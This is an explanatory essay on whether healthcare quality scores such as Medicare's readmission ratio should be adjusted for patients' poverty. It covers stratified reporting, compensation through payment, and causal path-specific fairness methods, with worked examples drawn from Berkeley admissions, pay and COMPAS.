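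Nguyen, Gilstrap and colleagues (2019), in *Social Risk Adjustment of Quality Measures for Diabetes and Cardiovascular Disease*, studied 1,400 physician groups that treated about 1.7 million privately insured adults. They adjusted the groups' quality scores for the social makeup of each patient's ZIP code. Only two groups moved ten or more percentile points in the ranking for testing diabetic patients' blood sugar, but 330 groups, or 23.6%, moved that much in the ranking for keeping it under control. Ordering a test is largely up to the doctor, while controlling blood sugar also takes food, medicine and time that poor patients may lack. The National Quality Forum's panel would have predicted this pattern, which supports its advice to decide measure by measure whether to adjust.

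### Adjustment as the default

The data often don't show whether a gap comes from patients' hardship or from worse care. The forum's panel cited a study by Asch and colleagues in which richer and poorer patients received care of only slightly different quality, and Black and Hispanic patients received slightly better care than white patients. But Chatterjee and Werner cite research in which safety-net hospitals got lower ratings from patients and followed some recommended procedures less often than other hospitals, and patients' poverty is a weak excuse for skipping a procedure the hospital controls.

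In *Adjusting Quality Measures For Social Risk Factors Can Promote Equity*, Nerenz, Austin and colleagues (2021) propose adjustment as the default whenever there are valid empirical arguments for and against it. This would shift the burden of proof from people who want to adjust, where the National Quality Forum's old rule put it, to people who don't.

The readmissions example gives some support for this default. The right ratio is closer to the adjusted 1.00 than to the unadjusted 1.25 if worse care explains less than about 45% of the gap. If we have no idea how much of the gap worse care explains, this arithmetic doesn't make a strong case for either formula, so the default has to rest mainly on which error does more harm. Nerenz and colleagues see social adjustment as an important way to avoid making inequity worse.

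It would also be unreasonable to mark a practice down for not providing services it can't afford. Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarizes their argument, gives the example of free child care and transportation for every patient. These might well help people keep their appointments, but most practices couldn't afford them.

When Lipska and colleagues designed their measure of hospital admissions, their advisers generally agreed to adjust for poor neighborhoods and for areas with few specialists, but split over dual eligibility. Some thought doctors could reduce the risk associated with it, at least for patients in better-off neighborhoods. Medicare adjusted for the first two factors and left out dual eligibility, partly because a separate bonus already compensated doctors with many dually eligible patients. Under the default rule, a split like this would probably have led Medicare to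 include it. The scores with and without dual eligibility had a correlation of 0.997, though 14.4% of the practices would have moved by one tenth of the ranking.

### Contests between rich and poor schools

Nerenz and colleagues want a score that measures quality as accurately as possible. In *Choosing the Right Growth Measure* (*Education Next*, 2014), University of Missouri economists Mark Ehlert, Cory Koedel, Eric Parsons and Michael Podgursky go further and argue that a school system should adjust fully for poverty even if schools serving poor students really are worse.

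They compared three ways of rating 1,846 Missouri schools, using nearly 1.6 million records of pupils' progress in mathematics from 2007 to 2011. The simplest, student growth percentiles, compares each pupil with others who had the same earlier scores and does not adjust for background, much like Progress 8. A one-step model estimates the effects of schools and of background at the same time. The two-step model, which the economists prefer, first predicts pupils' scores from their earlier results and the characteristics of the pupils and their schools, including race and poverty. It then rates each school only on how far its pupils scored above or below the predictions.

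Schools where at least 80% of pupils qualified for free or reduced-price lunches made up 4% of the top quarter under growth percentiles, 10% under the one-step model and 15% under the two-step model. The two-step ranking is "proportional", meaning that rich and poor schools are about equally likely to come near the top. Schools with similar pupils still differed widely, so the method does not rate every school as average.

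The economists admit that the two-step model may adjust too much. If poor children attend worse schools, the first step counts the resulting gap as a normal part of being poor. They accept this because they want ratings that improve teaching. They argue that a school with many poor pupils can learn more from a successful school like itself than from one in a rich suburb, and that a system whose losers are mostly poor schools makes it even harder for those schools to hire and keep teachers. They would also publish pupils' raw test scores so that everyone can see how far behind poor schools are.

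Their other reason is that matching each school with similar ones gives both rich and poor schools a reason to try. They say research on incentives shows that people try less hard when competitors are badly matched. If a school for poor children starts ten points below the cutoff for a reward and could gain three by working harder, it gets nothing for the work. A rich school ten points above the cutoff can relax and still get the reward.

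This reasoning assumes that a small improvement doesn't change the reward or penalty. That is true of a prize that only the top quarter can win, or a rule that closes the lowest-ranked schools. Medicare's penalty, however, falls gradually as a hospital improves. Only a hospital whose excess readmissions put it well past the 3% cap is in the same position as the school ten points behind.

The Missouri study measured rankings, not effort, but there is some evidence about effort from hospitals. *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (2019), a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, discusses research by Gupta that used the program's lack of adjustment for poverty as a natural experiment. Hospitals with poorer patients were more likely to face penalties, and they also reduced readmissions more than other hospitals did. Gupta estimated that the program lowered readmission rates by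 about one percentage point. If an unfair contest had made the hospitals with poorer patients give up, they should have improved less than others. This inference fails if those hospitals would have improved faster anyway, which is possible because high rates often drift back toward the average without special effort.

*Opinions on the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, a national survey of hospital leaders, supports the same conclusion. In it, 75.8% agreed that the penalty did not account well enough for socioeconomic differences between hospitals, and 65.8% said the program had a great impact on their efforts to reduce readmissions. At least some of them must have thought the penalty unfair and worked harder anyway. Respondents may have overstated their efforts, and hospitals may put effort into the wrong things. Still, the claim that an unfair score discourages effort looks weak for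 a gradual penalty like Medicare's. It is more plausible for a school that faces closure unless it overtakes schools with much richer pupils.

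## The case for adjusting payment but not the published score

Both sides of the argument over adjustment tend to assume that Medicare will use one number to inform the public and to decide which hospitals lose money. In the running example, a hospital treats only poor people, 20% of its patients return, and its unadjusted ratio is 1.25. Publishing that ratio draws attention to the gap, but a fine based on it penalizes the hospital for returns caused by its patients' cold flats. A ratio of 1.00 spares the hospital the fine but hides the gap. Even the right ratio, 1.11, would inform the public poorly if published alone, because it leaves out the three percentage points due to hardship, which a government might be able to reduce.

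Some researchers therefore want to adjust the score and the payment for different variables. Jaffery and Gelb Safran (2021), in *Addressing social risk factors in value-based payment*, an essay on the blog of the journal Health Affairs, would keep poverty out of the performance score and put it into the payment formula. According to Lipska and colleagues, the planning office of the federal health department gave Congress part of the same advice, recommending against adjusting quality measures for social risk in public reporting.

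### Paying more for the same result

Jaffery and Gelb Safran suggest two ways to compensate hospitals and other providers that serve poorer people. One is to pay them more in advance, so that they can afford things like healthy food for diabetic patients. The other is to multiply their reward for good results. If the top standard for heart failure is a readmission rate below 10% for every hospital, one with very disadvantaged patients might earn twice as much for reaching it as one with well-off patients.

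Jaffery and Gelb Safran model the advance payment on the way Medicare handles illness. Medicare pays more for sicker patients, they argue, and then holds hospitals to the same readmission target whether or not their heart failure patients have other diseases. But the readmission formula raises a hospital's expected readmissions when its patients have other diseases, so Medicare adjusts both the payment and the score for illness. The precedent supports paying more for poor patients, but not leaving the score unadjusted for poverty. To justify that, they need the argument used by supporters of exclusion, that people have a particular reason to suspect hospitals of treating the poor worse.

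Jaffery and Gelb Safran cite a contract from Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, a private insurer, as evidence that a common standard works. The contract set the same range of targets for every provider and paid more for each step up the range. Providers with poorer patients improved so much that long-standing gaps closed. Jaffery and Gelb Safran doubt that a lower standard would have produced such gains, but the contract didn't test one. It also worked without extra money for treating the poor, so it is better evidence for the common standard than for compensation. The argument for compensation is mainly that it is fairer to providers and gives them less reason to avoid poor patients.

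### Four methods, four goals and five harms

In 2017, the National Academies committee sorted ten methods into four categories: stratified reporting, adjusted scores, adjusted payment and redesigned incentives. The last category includes bonuses for small gaps between groups or for improving on one's own past results.

The committee judged the methods against four goals: smaller gaps in access, quality and outcomes; better and more efficient care for all patients; fair and accurate reporting; and fair pay for providers. It regarded the last two as means to the first two. It also listed five possible harms. Providers might avoid disadvantaged patients, have less reason to improve those patients' care, or receive too little money for treating them. The public might conclude that different people are entitled to different standards of care, and gaps might become harder to see.

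| Method | Goals it serves | Harms it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified reporting | Smaller gaps, better care, fair reporting | A slight appearance of different standards; any underpayment continues |
| Adjusted scores | Fair reporting, and the other three goals if payment depends on the scores | Weaker incentives, an appearance of different standards, hidden gaps |
| Adjusted payment | Fair pay, and smaller gaps and better care if providers invest the money | Weaker incentives if poor results earn money; avoidance of poor patients if unadjusted scores stay public |
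| Redesigned incentives | Smaller gaps, better care, fair pay | Rewards for providers whose results are still poor |

Public reports reveal gaps between patient groups only if they stratify each hospital's results by group. Listing safety-net hospitals separately from others doesn't show how poor patients fare within each hospital. Publishing adjusted and unadjusted scores side by side doesn't show this either, because two hospitals with very different gaps can have the same two scores.

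The committee recommended reporting results separately for each group (stratified reporting), together with either adjusted scores or adjusted payment, and found neither combination obviously better. This seems right, because once the group figures are published, the only remaining reasons to leave the score unadjusted are the symbolic objection to adjusting it and the worry that many people will read only the summary.

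### Compensation and the incentive to improve

Critics of adjusted payment object that it can reward bad care, and the committee gave the same warning. How serious the problem is depends on the form of the compensation. Suppose that Medicare fines a hospital $10,000 for every 0.01 by which its unadjusted ratio exceeds 1, and that the hospital for the poor could cut its readmissions from 20% to 18% by fixing its care:

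| Payment rule | Net loss at 20% | Net loss at 18% | Gain from improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | $250,000 | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Fine based on a ratio adjusted for poverty | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Half the usual fine | $125,000 | $62,500 | $62,500 |
| Usual fine, with $125,000 paid in advance | $125,000 | $0 | $125,000 |

Using an adjusted ratio for the fine removes the financial reason to improve, just as adjusting the published score would. The only difference is that the public still sees 1.25. The advance works better because the hospital receives it whatever its results, so it gains as much money by improving as it would without the advance. A hospital breaks even if its care is faultless and loses money for any neglect of its patients.

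However, we know $125,000 is the right advance only because we know that hardship accounts for three of the five points. Jaffery and Gelb Safran would base the amount on the extra resources needed to get good results with poor patients, which are also hard to estimate. Still, a mistake in the advance does less damage than a mistake in a score, because too large an advance wastes money but doesn't change the published figures or the gain from improving.

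A hospital could also spend the advance on something other than its poor patients. Jaffery and Gelb Safran accept that the method may need new funding and that someone would have to hold providers accountable for using it well. They also admit that larger rewards could make some providers content with their current results.

Medicare has used a similar arrangement for doctors. It gave them a separate bonus of up to five points on their overall score, depending on how sick their patients were and how many were dual-eligible. This bonus helped justify leaving dual eligibility out of Lipska and colleagues' measure. Like the advance, the bonus depended on who the patients were and not on how they fared. The measure could still show a difference between practices. The median was 37.4 admissions per 100 patients a year among those with the fewest dual-eligible patients and 39.8 among those with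 the most.

### Measuring the gap inside one hospital

If a hospital published separate readmission rates for its poor and better-off patients, the difference would partly reflect illness, because poor patients are often sicker. Lloren, Liu and colleagues (2019) extended Medicare's readmission formula to deal with this in *Measuring hospital-specific disparities by dual eligibility and race to reduce health inequities*.

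The usual formula estimates a patient's risk from age, illness and a hospital effect, which raises or lowers the risk of everyone treated there. Lloren and colleagues added a second hospital effect that applies only to dual-eligible patients. In simplified form:

log-odds of readmission = age and illness + hospital effect + (average gap + this hospital's deviation from it) × dual eligibility

The odds are the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning, and the log-odds are their logarithm. The dual-eligibility variable is 1 for dual-eligible patients and 0 for everyone else. The full model also includes each hospital's share of dual-eligible patients, to separate the effect of being poor at a given hospital from the effect of using a hospital with many poor patients.

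The researchers then took an imaginary patient of average age and health and, for each hospital, calculated twice the patient's chance of readmission, once with dual eligibility and once without. The difference is the hospital's gap. Suppose the chance without dual eligibility is 16%, so the odds are 16/84 = 0.190. If dual eligibility multiplies the odds by 1.09, the average effect for heart attack patients, they rise to 0.208. The chance is then 0.208/1.208 = 17.2%, and the gap is 1.2 percentage points.

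Lloren and colleagues applied the method to more than three million admissions between July 2012 and June 2015:

| Condition | Dual-eligible patients readmitted | Other patients readmitted | Raw gap | Median gap inside hospitals, adjusted for age and illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 21.7% | 16.0% | 5.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Heart failure | 25.2% | 21.2% | 4.0 points | 1.1 points |
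| Pneumonia | 19.4% | 16.3% | 3.1 points | 0.6 points |

Most of the raw gap disappeared after adjustment, so even stratified figures depend on the choice of variables. If poor patients arrive sicker because of bad care earlier in life, adjusting for how sick they are leaves that injustice out of the gap. The adjusted gap is more useful to a hospital studying how it treats its own patients, and the raw gap is more useful to a government studying how poor people fare.

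The researchers also found that Black patients had 15% higher odds of readmission after pneumonia than white patients with similar illnesses at the same hospital. The median gap was 1.9 points.

Any gap that remains after adjusting for illness counts against the hospital, including any extra risk from living alone. Lloren and colleagues defend this by arguing that hospitals can do something about such risks, and they point out that some hospitals with very many disadvantaged patients perform well. Supporters of exclusion make the same assumption about the unadjusted ratio.

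### Medicare's confidential reports

Medicare first tried stratified reporting in private. In September 2018 it sent hospitals figures on pneumonia readmissions among their dual-eligible and other patients, as Alberti and Baker (2020) describe in *Dual eligible patients are not the same*. Each hospital could compare its gap between the two groups with the national average. Later reports covered five more conditions. By 2022 some of Medicare's confidential reports also split results by race and ethnicity, according to CMS's *Volunteer for a Quality Reporting Program Focus Group on the Disparity Methods* (2023). None of these figures affected payment.

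The reports appear to have ended. In August 2025 CMS (2025) told hospitals that it would no longer report results on maternity care measures by race, ethnicity or type of insurance, even confidentially, or calculate disparities between those groups. CMS (2026) included no disparity results when it listed the contents of its readmission reports in June 2026, and the subject lines of its notices to hospitals from January to mid-September don't mention them. This evidence is indirect, since none of these notices announces an end to the readmission comparisons.

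In June 2025 Medicare also said it would not enforce a rule requiring private Medicare plans to publish disparities in how they approve and deny care (Correa (2025), in *CMS Suspends New Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization Transparency Rules Amid Public Concerns*). California, by contrast, requires hospitals to report results every year by race, language, insurance and other characteristics, with a plan for reducing the gaps. HCAI, the state agency that collects the reports, updated its instructions in April 2026.

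National averages can't replace such figures. CMS's *July 2025 Public Reporting HSRs* (2025) gives a readmission rate of 13.6% for heart attack patients between July 2021 and June 2024, down from the 16.8% that Lloren and colleagues found for 2012 to 2015. The average doesn't show whether the rate also fell for poor patients.

### Small samples and unlike patients

Many hospitals treat too few poor patients for a reliable comparison. Lloren and colleagues considered requiring at least 25 patients overall and 12 in each group. Even with three years of data, only 1,528 of 4,220 hospitals met that minimum for heart attacks. Twelve is a very low minimum, because one extra readmission among 12 patients raises the rate by about eight percentage points.

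The researchers could rarely be confident that a particular hospital had a gap between dual-eligible and other patients. They identified seven such hospitals for pneumonia, one for heart failure and none for heart attack. For heart attack and heart failure, they could not show that the gap differed between hospitals. They were more successful when they compared Black and white pneumonia patients, identifying a gap at 237 hospitals.

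Supporters of stratified reporting reply that Medicare can combine data from more years or several conditions. The National Academies committee added that poor patients are concentrated in relatively few hospitals, so the hospitals with enough data probably treat nearly all of them. That addresses the worry about coverage, but estimates from samples like these are still imprecise, so stratified figures are better at showing a national gap than at identifying the hospitals responsible for it.

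Alberti and Baker raise a different objection. Dual-eligible patients at one hospital may face much harder conditions than those at another. In their county data, adjusting for air pollution, severe housing problems and food insecurity reduced the apparent effect of dual eligibility on readmissions by 22%. County averages describe individual patients poorly, but the objection is sound. Jaffery and Gelb Safran acknowledge the related weakness that states have different rules about who qualifies for Medicaid.

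Alberti and Baker would compare only hospitals whose dual-eligible patients live in similar conditions. This would be fairer, but it would also bring adjustment back into the figures meant to show the gap.

### Which number hospitals respond to

Hospitals may not give equal attention to the published score and the one used for payment. If a hospital publishes a ratio of 1.25 but Medicare bases the fine on 1.00, its managers have little financial reason to care about the first figure. Publicity may still affect them, but sometimes for the worse. The committee warned that a hospital could protect its reputation by avoiding poor patients, even if Medicare compensated it for treating them.

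One reply is to pay hospitals for narrowing the gap between their disadvantaged patients and their other patients. The committee suggested scoring each hospital separately on the two groups and adding the points, perhaps with extra points for reducing the gap. Medicare adopted an equity bonus in another hospital program and later removed it. But small samples and differences among dual-eligible patients become more serious problems when money depends on the gap. Alberti and Baker warn that penalties for gaps would probably fall unfairly on hospitals whose patients face the worst conditions.

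Paying hospitals in advance avoids much of this difficulty, because Medicare can keep basing the fine on the published, unadjusted ratio.

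## The case for sorting causal paths into fair and unfair

Adjusting a hospital's score for poverty doesn't separate the effects of hardship from those of worse care, and neither does leaving poverty out. So before deciding whether to include poverty, researchers who work with causal diagrams ask by which routes it affects readmission and which of those routes the hospital should answer for. Then they look for variables that separate the routes.

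### Berkeley's graduate admissions

In the fall of 1973, the University of California at Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) explains that each department made its own decisions and admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women applied more often to the most selective departments.

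This can happen, for example, if one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, whatever their sex. If 60% of men but only 35% of women apply to the easier department, the overall admission rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44% for men and 0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 20% = 34% for women.

The gap vanishes when men and women are compared within departments, but that comparison excuses whatever led women to choose different departments. Many accounts of the case leave out this second point. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, who published the Berkeley study in 1975, did not think the influences on women's choices were harmless. Loftus and colleagues quote their conclusion that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward crowded and poorly funded fields.

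Whether department choice is a fair path depends on whom we are judging. An admissions committee can't change what its female applicants learned about mathematics as girls, so it seems fair to judge the committee only by how it treats the men and women who apply to its own department. The university has less of an excuse, because it helps decide how many places and how much money each department gets. A society that steers girls away from some subjects has even less. More data on admission rates wouldn't settle which of these judgments to make.

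### Effects along one route

In a causal diagram of the Berkeley case, one arrow runs from sex to department and another from department to admission. A third arrow, directly from sex to admission, represents any bias in the committees' decisions. Let A be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let M be the department, and let Y be 1 if the applicant gets in. Y(1) is the outcome if the applicant were a woman, including everything that would follow from being one. The *total effect* of sex is the average of Y(1) − Y(0).

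To separate the routes, researchers use a *nested counterfactual*, which places one "what if" inside another. Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for a woman who applies to the department she would have chosen as a man. It gives two further definitions:

- The *direct effect* is the average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0). Only the committee's view of the applicant's sex changes.
- The *indirect effect* is the average of Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)). Only the department changes.

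The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. On this diagram, the direct effect at Berkeley was close to zero, so nearly all of the gap was indirect.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, connect the direct effect to a US appeals court's 1996 account of employment discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have treated an otherwise identical worker of another race the same way. They also give an example of two causal paths that someone could actually separate. A person wearing a nicotine patch gets a smoker's dose of nicotine but a nonsmoker's exposure to smoke.

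When there are several mediators, some indirect routes may be fair and others unfair. A *path-specific effect* is the part of the total effect that goes through chosen routes. To calculate it, researchers take the average of Y with A set to 1 along those routes and 0 along all others, then subtract the average of Y(0). *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) defines unfairness as this effect along the unfair routes.

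Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a construction firm that is hiring. Gender may affect how many children applicants have and how they do on a strength test. The firm may reasonably consider strength, but not gender itself or children. The unfair effect of gender on hiring therefore combines its direct effect with its effect through children. At an accounting firm, the effect through strength would be unfair too.

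### A worked example with pay

Suppose an employer underpays one of two equally large groups of workers. A is 1 for members of the underpaid group. M is the number of years of experience a worker lacks, and R is the number of points a prejudiced supervisor takes off the worker's rating. Y is how far the worker's pay falls short of the full rate, in thousands of dollars:

Y = 2A + 3M + 4R, with M = 0.5A and R = 0.25A, plus independent noise in each equation

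So the employer pays each member of the group $2,000 less outright, and takes off another $3,000 for each missing year of experience and $4,000 for each lost point. On average, members of the group have half a year less experience than other workers and lose a quarter of a point more.

| Workers compared | Average gap | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $4,500 | 2 + 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 |
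| Workers with the same experience | $3,000 | 2 + 4 × 0.25 |
| Workers with the same experience and rating | $2,000 | 2 |

If experience is a fair reason for lower pay and the supervisor's rating is not, the unjust part of the gap is $3,000. The nested counterfactual, which sets A to 1 everywhere except on the route through experience, gives the same answer, 2 + 0 + 1 = 3.

An analyst might add the rating to the formula, believing that more controls make a comparison more careful. The gap would then shrink to $2,000, hiding $1,000 of injustice. But if the rating were accurate, and members of the group lacked experience because the employer had refused to hire them earlier, the right comparison would be between workers with the same rating, whatever their experience. The unjust gap would then be 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5, or $3,500.

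### Three ways to build a fair predictor

Now suppose the employer fits a formula to past pay and uses it to recommend pay. Without a correction, the formula will repeat the injustice. Researchers have proposed several corrections, which differ in how much of a worker's record they keep.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, treat every route from group membership as unfair. They call a prediction *counterfactually fair* if the same person would have received it as a member of the other group, after changing everything that group membership affects. In symbols, for every possible prediction y and every alternative group a′:

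P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the prediction, X is what the designer has on record about the person, and U stands for background traits that group membership doesn't affect. The arrow means the model sets the group to that value.

Removing the group from a formula does not make it fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. If members of one race also like red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents, a formula that uses color alone overcharges them. In the linear version of the example, a formula that uses both color and race avoids this, because including race helps separate aggression from a preference for red cars.

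To build a fair predictor, the designer first writes down a causal model of how group membership and background traits produce the recorded facts. The designer then infers each person's likely background traits from their record. Finally, the designer trains the predictor on those traits and any recorded facts that group membership doesn't affect.

If a worker in the underpaid group lacks one year of experience and has lost one rating point, the method subtracts the group's average disadvantage of half a year and a quarter of a point, and counts only the remaining 0.5 years and 0.75 points against the worker. The recommended shortfall is 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.75 = 4.5, or $4,500, while the uncorrected formula would give 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, or $9,000.

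Kusner and colleagues tried their method on records of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from college grades and entrance exam scores. The typical error was 0.873 when the model also used race and sex, and 0.894 without them. With test scores and grades corrected as in the pay example, the error was 0.918, about 5% higher than with all the information.

Nabi and Shpitser remove only the causal paths that the designer marked as unfair. They look for a formula that estimates the unfair effect from the available data, then fit the model as closely as possible to past outcomes while keeping that effect within set limits. Developers can place similar constraints on a reward model.

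New applicants still come from a world with discrimination, and their records show its effects, so constraining the model isn't enough. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes the solution as mapping each new case from the "unfair world" to a "fair world." Nabi and Shpitser replace the affected parts of a person's record with averages. The worker's rating would no longer count, and the recommended shortfall would be $3,000, for the missing year alone.

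They tested the method on data about COMPAS, a score that American courts use in deciding whether to release defendants before trial. For illustration, they assumed that prior convictions are a fair route from race to predicted reoffending and that only the direct route is unfair. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the odds of predicted reoffending by 1.3. Keeping that figure between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered the model's accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while dropping race lowered it to 64.0%. But the constrained model is fair only if prior convictions really are a fair route. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the effect of race through prior convictions is also unfair.

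Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that averaging discards too much information, because a low rating may reflect poor work as well as prejudice. They instead remove the unfair route's effect from each affected fact and predict from the corrected record. The worker's corrected record still shows the full missing year, because experience is a fair route, but only 0.75 of the lost rating point. The recommended shortfall is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 6, or $6,000.

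| Method | Missing years that count | Lost points that count | Recommended shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | $9,000 |
| Kusner and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.75 | $4,500 |
| Nabi and Shpitser | 1 | None | $3,000 |
| Chiappa and Gillam | 1 | 0.75 | $6,000 |

The table leaves out any constant that a fitted model would add to every worker's figure. It also assumes that a missing year of experience still costs $3,000 after fitting, which may not hold. Nabi and Shpitser note that in a simple linear model, requiring a direct effect of zero is the same as dropping the group from the formula. If the employer does this and predicts the shortfall from experience alone, a lack of experience becomes partly a sign that a worker belongs to the underpaid group. If the variance of M is 0.25, the fitted cost of a missing year rises to $4,500, and the formula treats $2,250 of the gap as normal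 when only $1,500 is fair.

The same thing could happen in Medicare's readmission formula, which includes illness but not poverty. If poor patients get worse care, illnesses that are common among them will look more dangerous than they are, and adjusting for those illnesses will excuse some of the bad care. Chiappa and Gillam's approach avoids this in a correct linear model, because it estimates the effect of experience with the group still in the formula and subtracts the unfair part afterward.

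Chiappa and Gillam compared the two approaches on census records, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The unfair paths were the direct one from sex to income and those through marital status. They report that Nabi and Shpitser's method was 72% accurate and their own about 80%, compared with roughly 83% for an uncorrected model. However, the accuracy of their own method fell to 74% with further training. In a second test, they added artificial discrimination to Berkeley data on 4,526 applicants and tried to remove it. Their predictions were 67.1% accurate, close to the 67.9% possible using department choice alone. They knew exactly which bias to remove because they had added it, but an employer or a hospital regulator would not know this.

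These methods are for making fair decisions about people, but the same arithmetic applies to a hospital's expected rate, which should include the fair routes and leave out the unfair ones. In the readmissions example, that gives the right ratio of 1.11. Full counterfactual fairness would give rich and poor patients the same expected rate, much as the unadjusted formula does. It would be even stricter than Medicare's formula because it would also not adjust for illness that poverty had caused.

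Enforcing this kind of fairness may worsen more than accuracy. Other researchers have proved that causal fairness rules typically lead to dominated policies, meaning another policy would do better on every goal at stake.

### What the data can't show

The pay example works because its equations are known and the noise in each is independent of the rest. In real data, something unmeasured often affects both a mediator and the outcome. Suppose the noise in M is ill health, and each unit of it reduces experience by a year and also directly reduces pay by $2,000. Members of the underpaid group already have half a year less experience on average for other reasons. Those with the same experience as other workers must therefore be half a unit healthier on average, which raises their pay by $1,000. The gap between workers with the same experience shrinks from $3,000 to $2,000, although the employer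 treats the group just as badly as before.

The Berkeley comparison has the same weakness. If academic preparation affects both where applicants apply and whether they get in, men and women in the same department may differ in preparation, so equal admission rates may hide a bias.

Selection into the data causes a related problem. Loftus and colleagues give the example of police records, which show drug possession only among people the police have stopped. Suppose officers stop members of one race at random and members of another only when they behave suspiciously. The records can then show a difference in possession between the races even if there is none in the population. Hospital data likewise include only people a hospital admitted. If poor people with mild pneumonia stay at home while better-off people with the same illness go to hospital, the poor patients in the data will look less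 healthy than poor people with pneumonia in general.

Statisticians call a causal effect *unidentifiable* when even unlimited data can't determine it. Suppose a bank lends to half the applicants of each race. Race might make no difference to anyone, or it might decide every case, because half of all applicants would get a loan only if they were white and the other half only if they were Black. The lending figures would be the same either way. A similar example by Loftus and colleagues shows why a rule about averages can't guarantee the fairness to individuals that counterfactual fairness promises. An experiment with randomly assigned names wouldn't settle the matter either, since each application would carry only one name.

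Nabi and Shpitser suggest several ways to proceed when a path-specific effect is unidentifiable. Researchers can try to measure the missing common cause. They can constrain the combined effect of a larger set of paths, if that effect is identifiable, although this limits the unfair part only if all the paths in the set have effects in the same direction. Or they can calculate the smallest and largest unfair effects that the data allow.

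*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a general method for calculating such limits, given a causal diagram. When both the cause and the outcome are yes-or-no variables, a person can respond in only four ways: yes regardless, no regardless, yes only with the cause, or yes only without it. The method searches every mixture of these types that fits the data and takes the extremes as the limits. In the bank example, the share of applicants whose race decides their case could be anything from 0% to 100%, a range that is correct but too wide to help a regulator set a fine.

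Kusner and colleagues accept that much of a causal model is conjecture that no data could refute. Loftus and colleagues reply that writing the assumptions down at least exposes them to criticism. That is an advantage over a formula whose designer makes the same assumptions without stating them. But a hospital that stood to lose money would have an incentive to dispute every arrow in the diagram.

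### Deciding which differences to excuse

Even a perfect causal model wouldn't show which causal paths are fair. Health researchers often start from a definition that the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, published in 2003. As summarized in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (Jackson, 2019), a disparity in health care is a difference in services that doesn't come from differences in patients' health needs or preferences. Researchers who apply this definition usually adjust for illness but not for income or insurance, so a gap caused by one group's worse insurance still counts as a disparity.

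Jackson calls a covariate *allowable* if it is a fair source of difference, and adjusts only for allowable ones when measuring a gap. Take a health system that wants to know why Black patients with high blood pressure are less likely than white patients to get it under control. One possible reason is that doctors step up treatment less often for Black patients. Jackson sorts the variables as follows:

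| Variable | Adjust for it when measuring the gap in blood pressure control? | Let doctors consider it when choosing treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Yes | Yes |
| Diabetes and initial blood pressure | No | Yes |
| Education and private insurance | No | No |

To see how much the doctors' decisions matter, the researcher imagines giving each Black patient the same chance of stronger treatment as white patients of the same age, sex, diabetes status and initial blood pressure. The model then predicts how far the gap in blood pressure control would shrink.

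The model includes education and insurance, even though they are not allowable, because they may affect both treatment and blood pressure. The researcher needs them to estimate the treatment's effect, but they don't excuse any of the gap. People arguing about risk adjustment often confuse these two uses, as if a variable in the model must also lower the standard.

Jackson offers several grounds for deciding what to allow. One is whether society can change a characteristic or its effects. Nobody can change a patient's age, for example, but doctors can adapt treatment to it. Another is how people have agreed to distribute a good, such as allocating medical treatment by clinical need.

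Jackson also points out that leaving out a variable can hide an injustice. Black patients are typically younger than white patients, and younger people control their blood pressure more easily. A comparison that doesn't adjust for age therefore makes the racial gap look smaller than it is among people of the same age.

The right label can also depend on what the measure is for. Black patients face more barriers to care, so they arrive with more chronic disease. Jackson would count that disease as part of the injustice in a study of how patients fare. But when an outside body compares clinics, Jackson accepts that existing illness may have to be allowable, because clinics might otherwise avoid complicated patients. On this view, the Berkeley committees and the society that raised their applicants should be judged by different measures, and so should a hospital and the government that sets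 its patients' welfare benefits.

Many standard statistical methods implicitly label covariates as allowable or not, so an analyst who picks one for convenience is still taking a position on what is fair. In Jackson's example, common estimators of direct and indirect effects treat every covariate as allowable, including education and insurance, and so understate the unjust gap. The linear Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a well-known method from economics, treats none as allowable, not even a patient's initial blood pressure.

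### Can race or sex be separated from its effects?

Sorting causal paths into fair and unfair assumes that a person's race or sex is separate from its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject this assumption. They ask what it would mean to measure the effect of being Catholic while holding constant belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass. That belief and practice are part of what being Catholic is, or in philosophical terms *constitute* it, rather than being caused by it.

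Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the same is true of sex. They argue that part of what it means to be a woman in our society is that people see mathematics as a subject for men. An arrow from sex to department choice implies that we could remove this pattern without otherwise changing sex. Causal models need that property, called *modularity*, because they calculate the effect of one route by changing it while the others stay fixed. If department choice helps constitute sex as a social category, we can't change department choice without also changing the category.

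Their argument also concerns why discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people for having attached earlobes would be irrational and unfair, but this wouldn't be discrimination in the sense that worries us about sex or race. It would be if society sorted people by their earlobes and steered them toward different careers. The patterns that a diagram treats as indirect effects are therefore what make the direct effect a serious wrong, so a model that leaves them out to isolate the direct effect also leaves out the reason to care about it.

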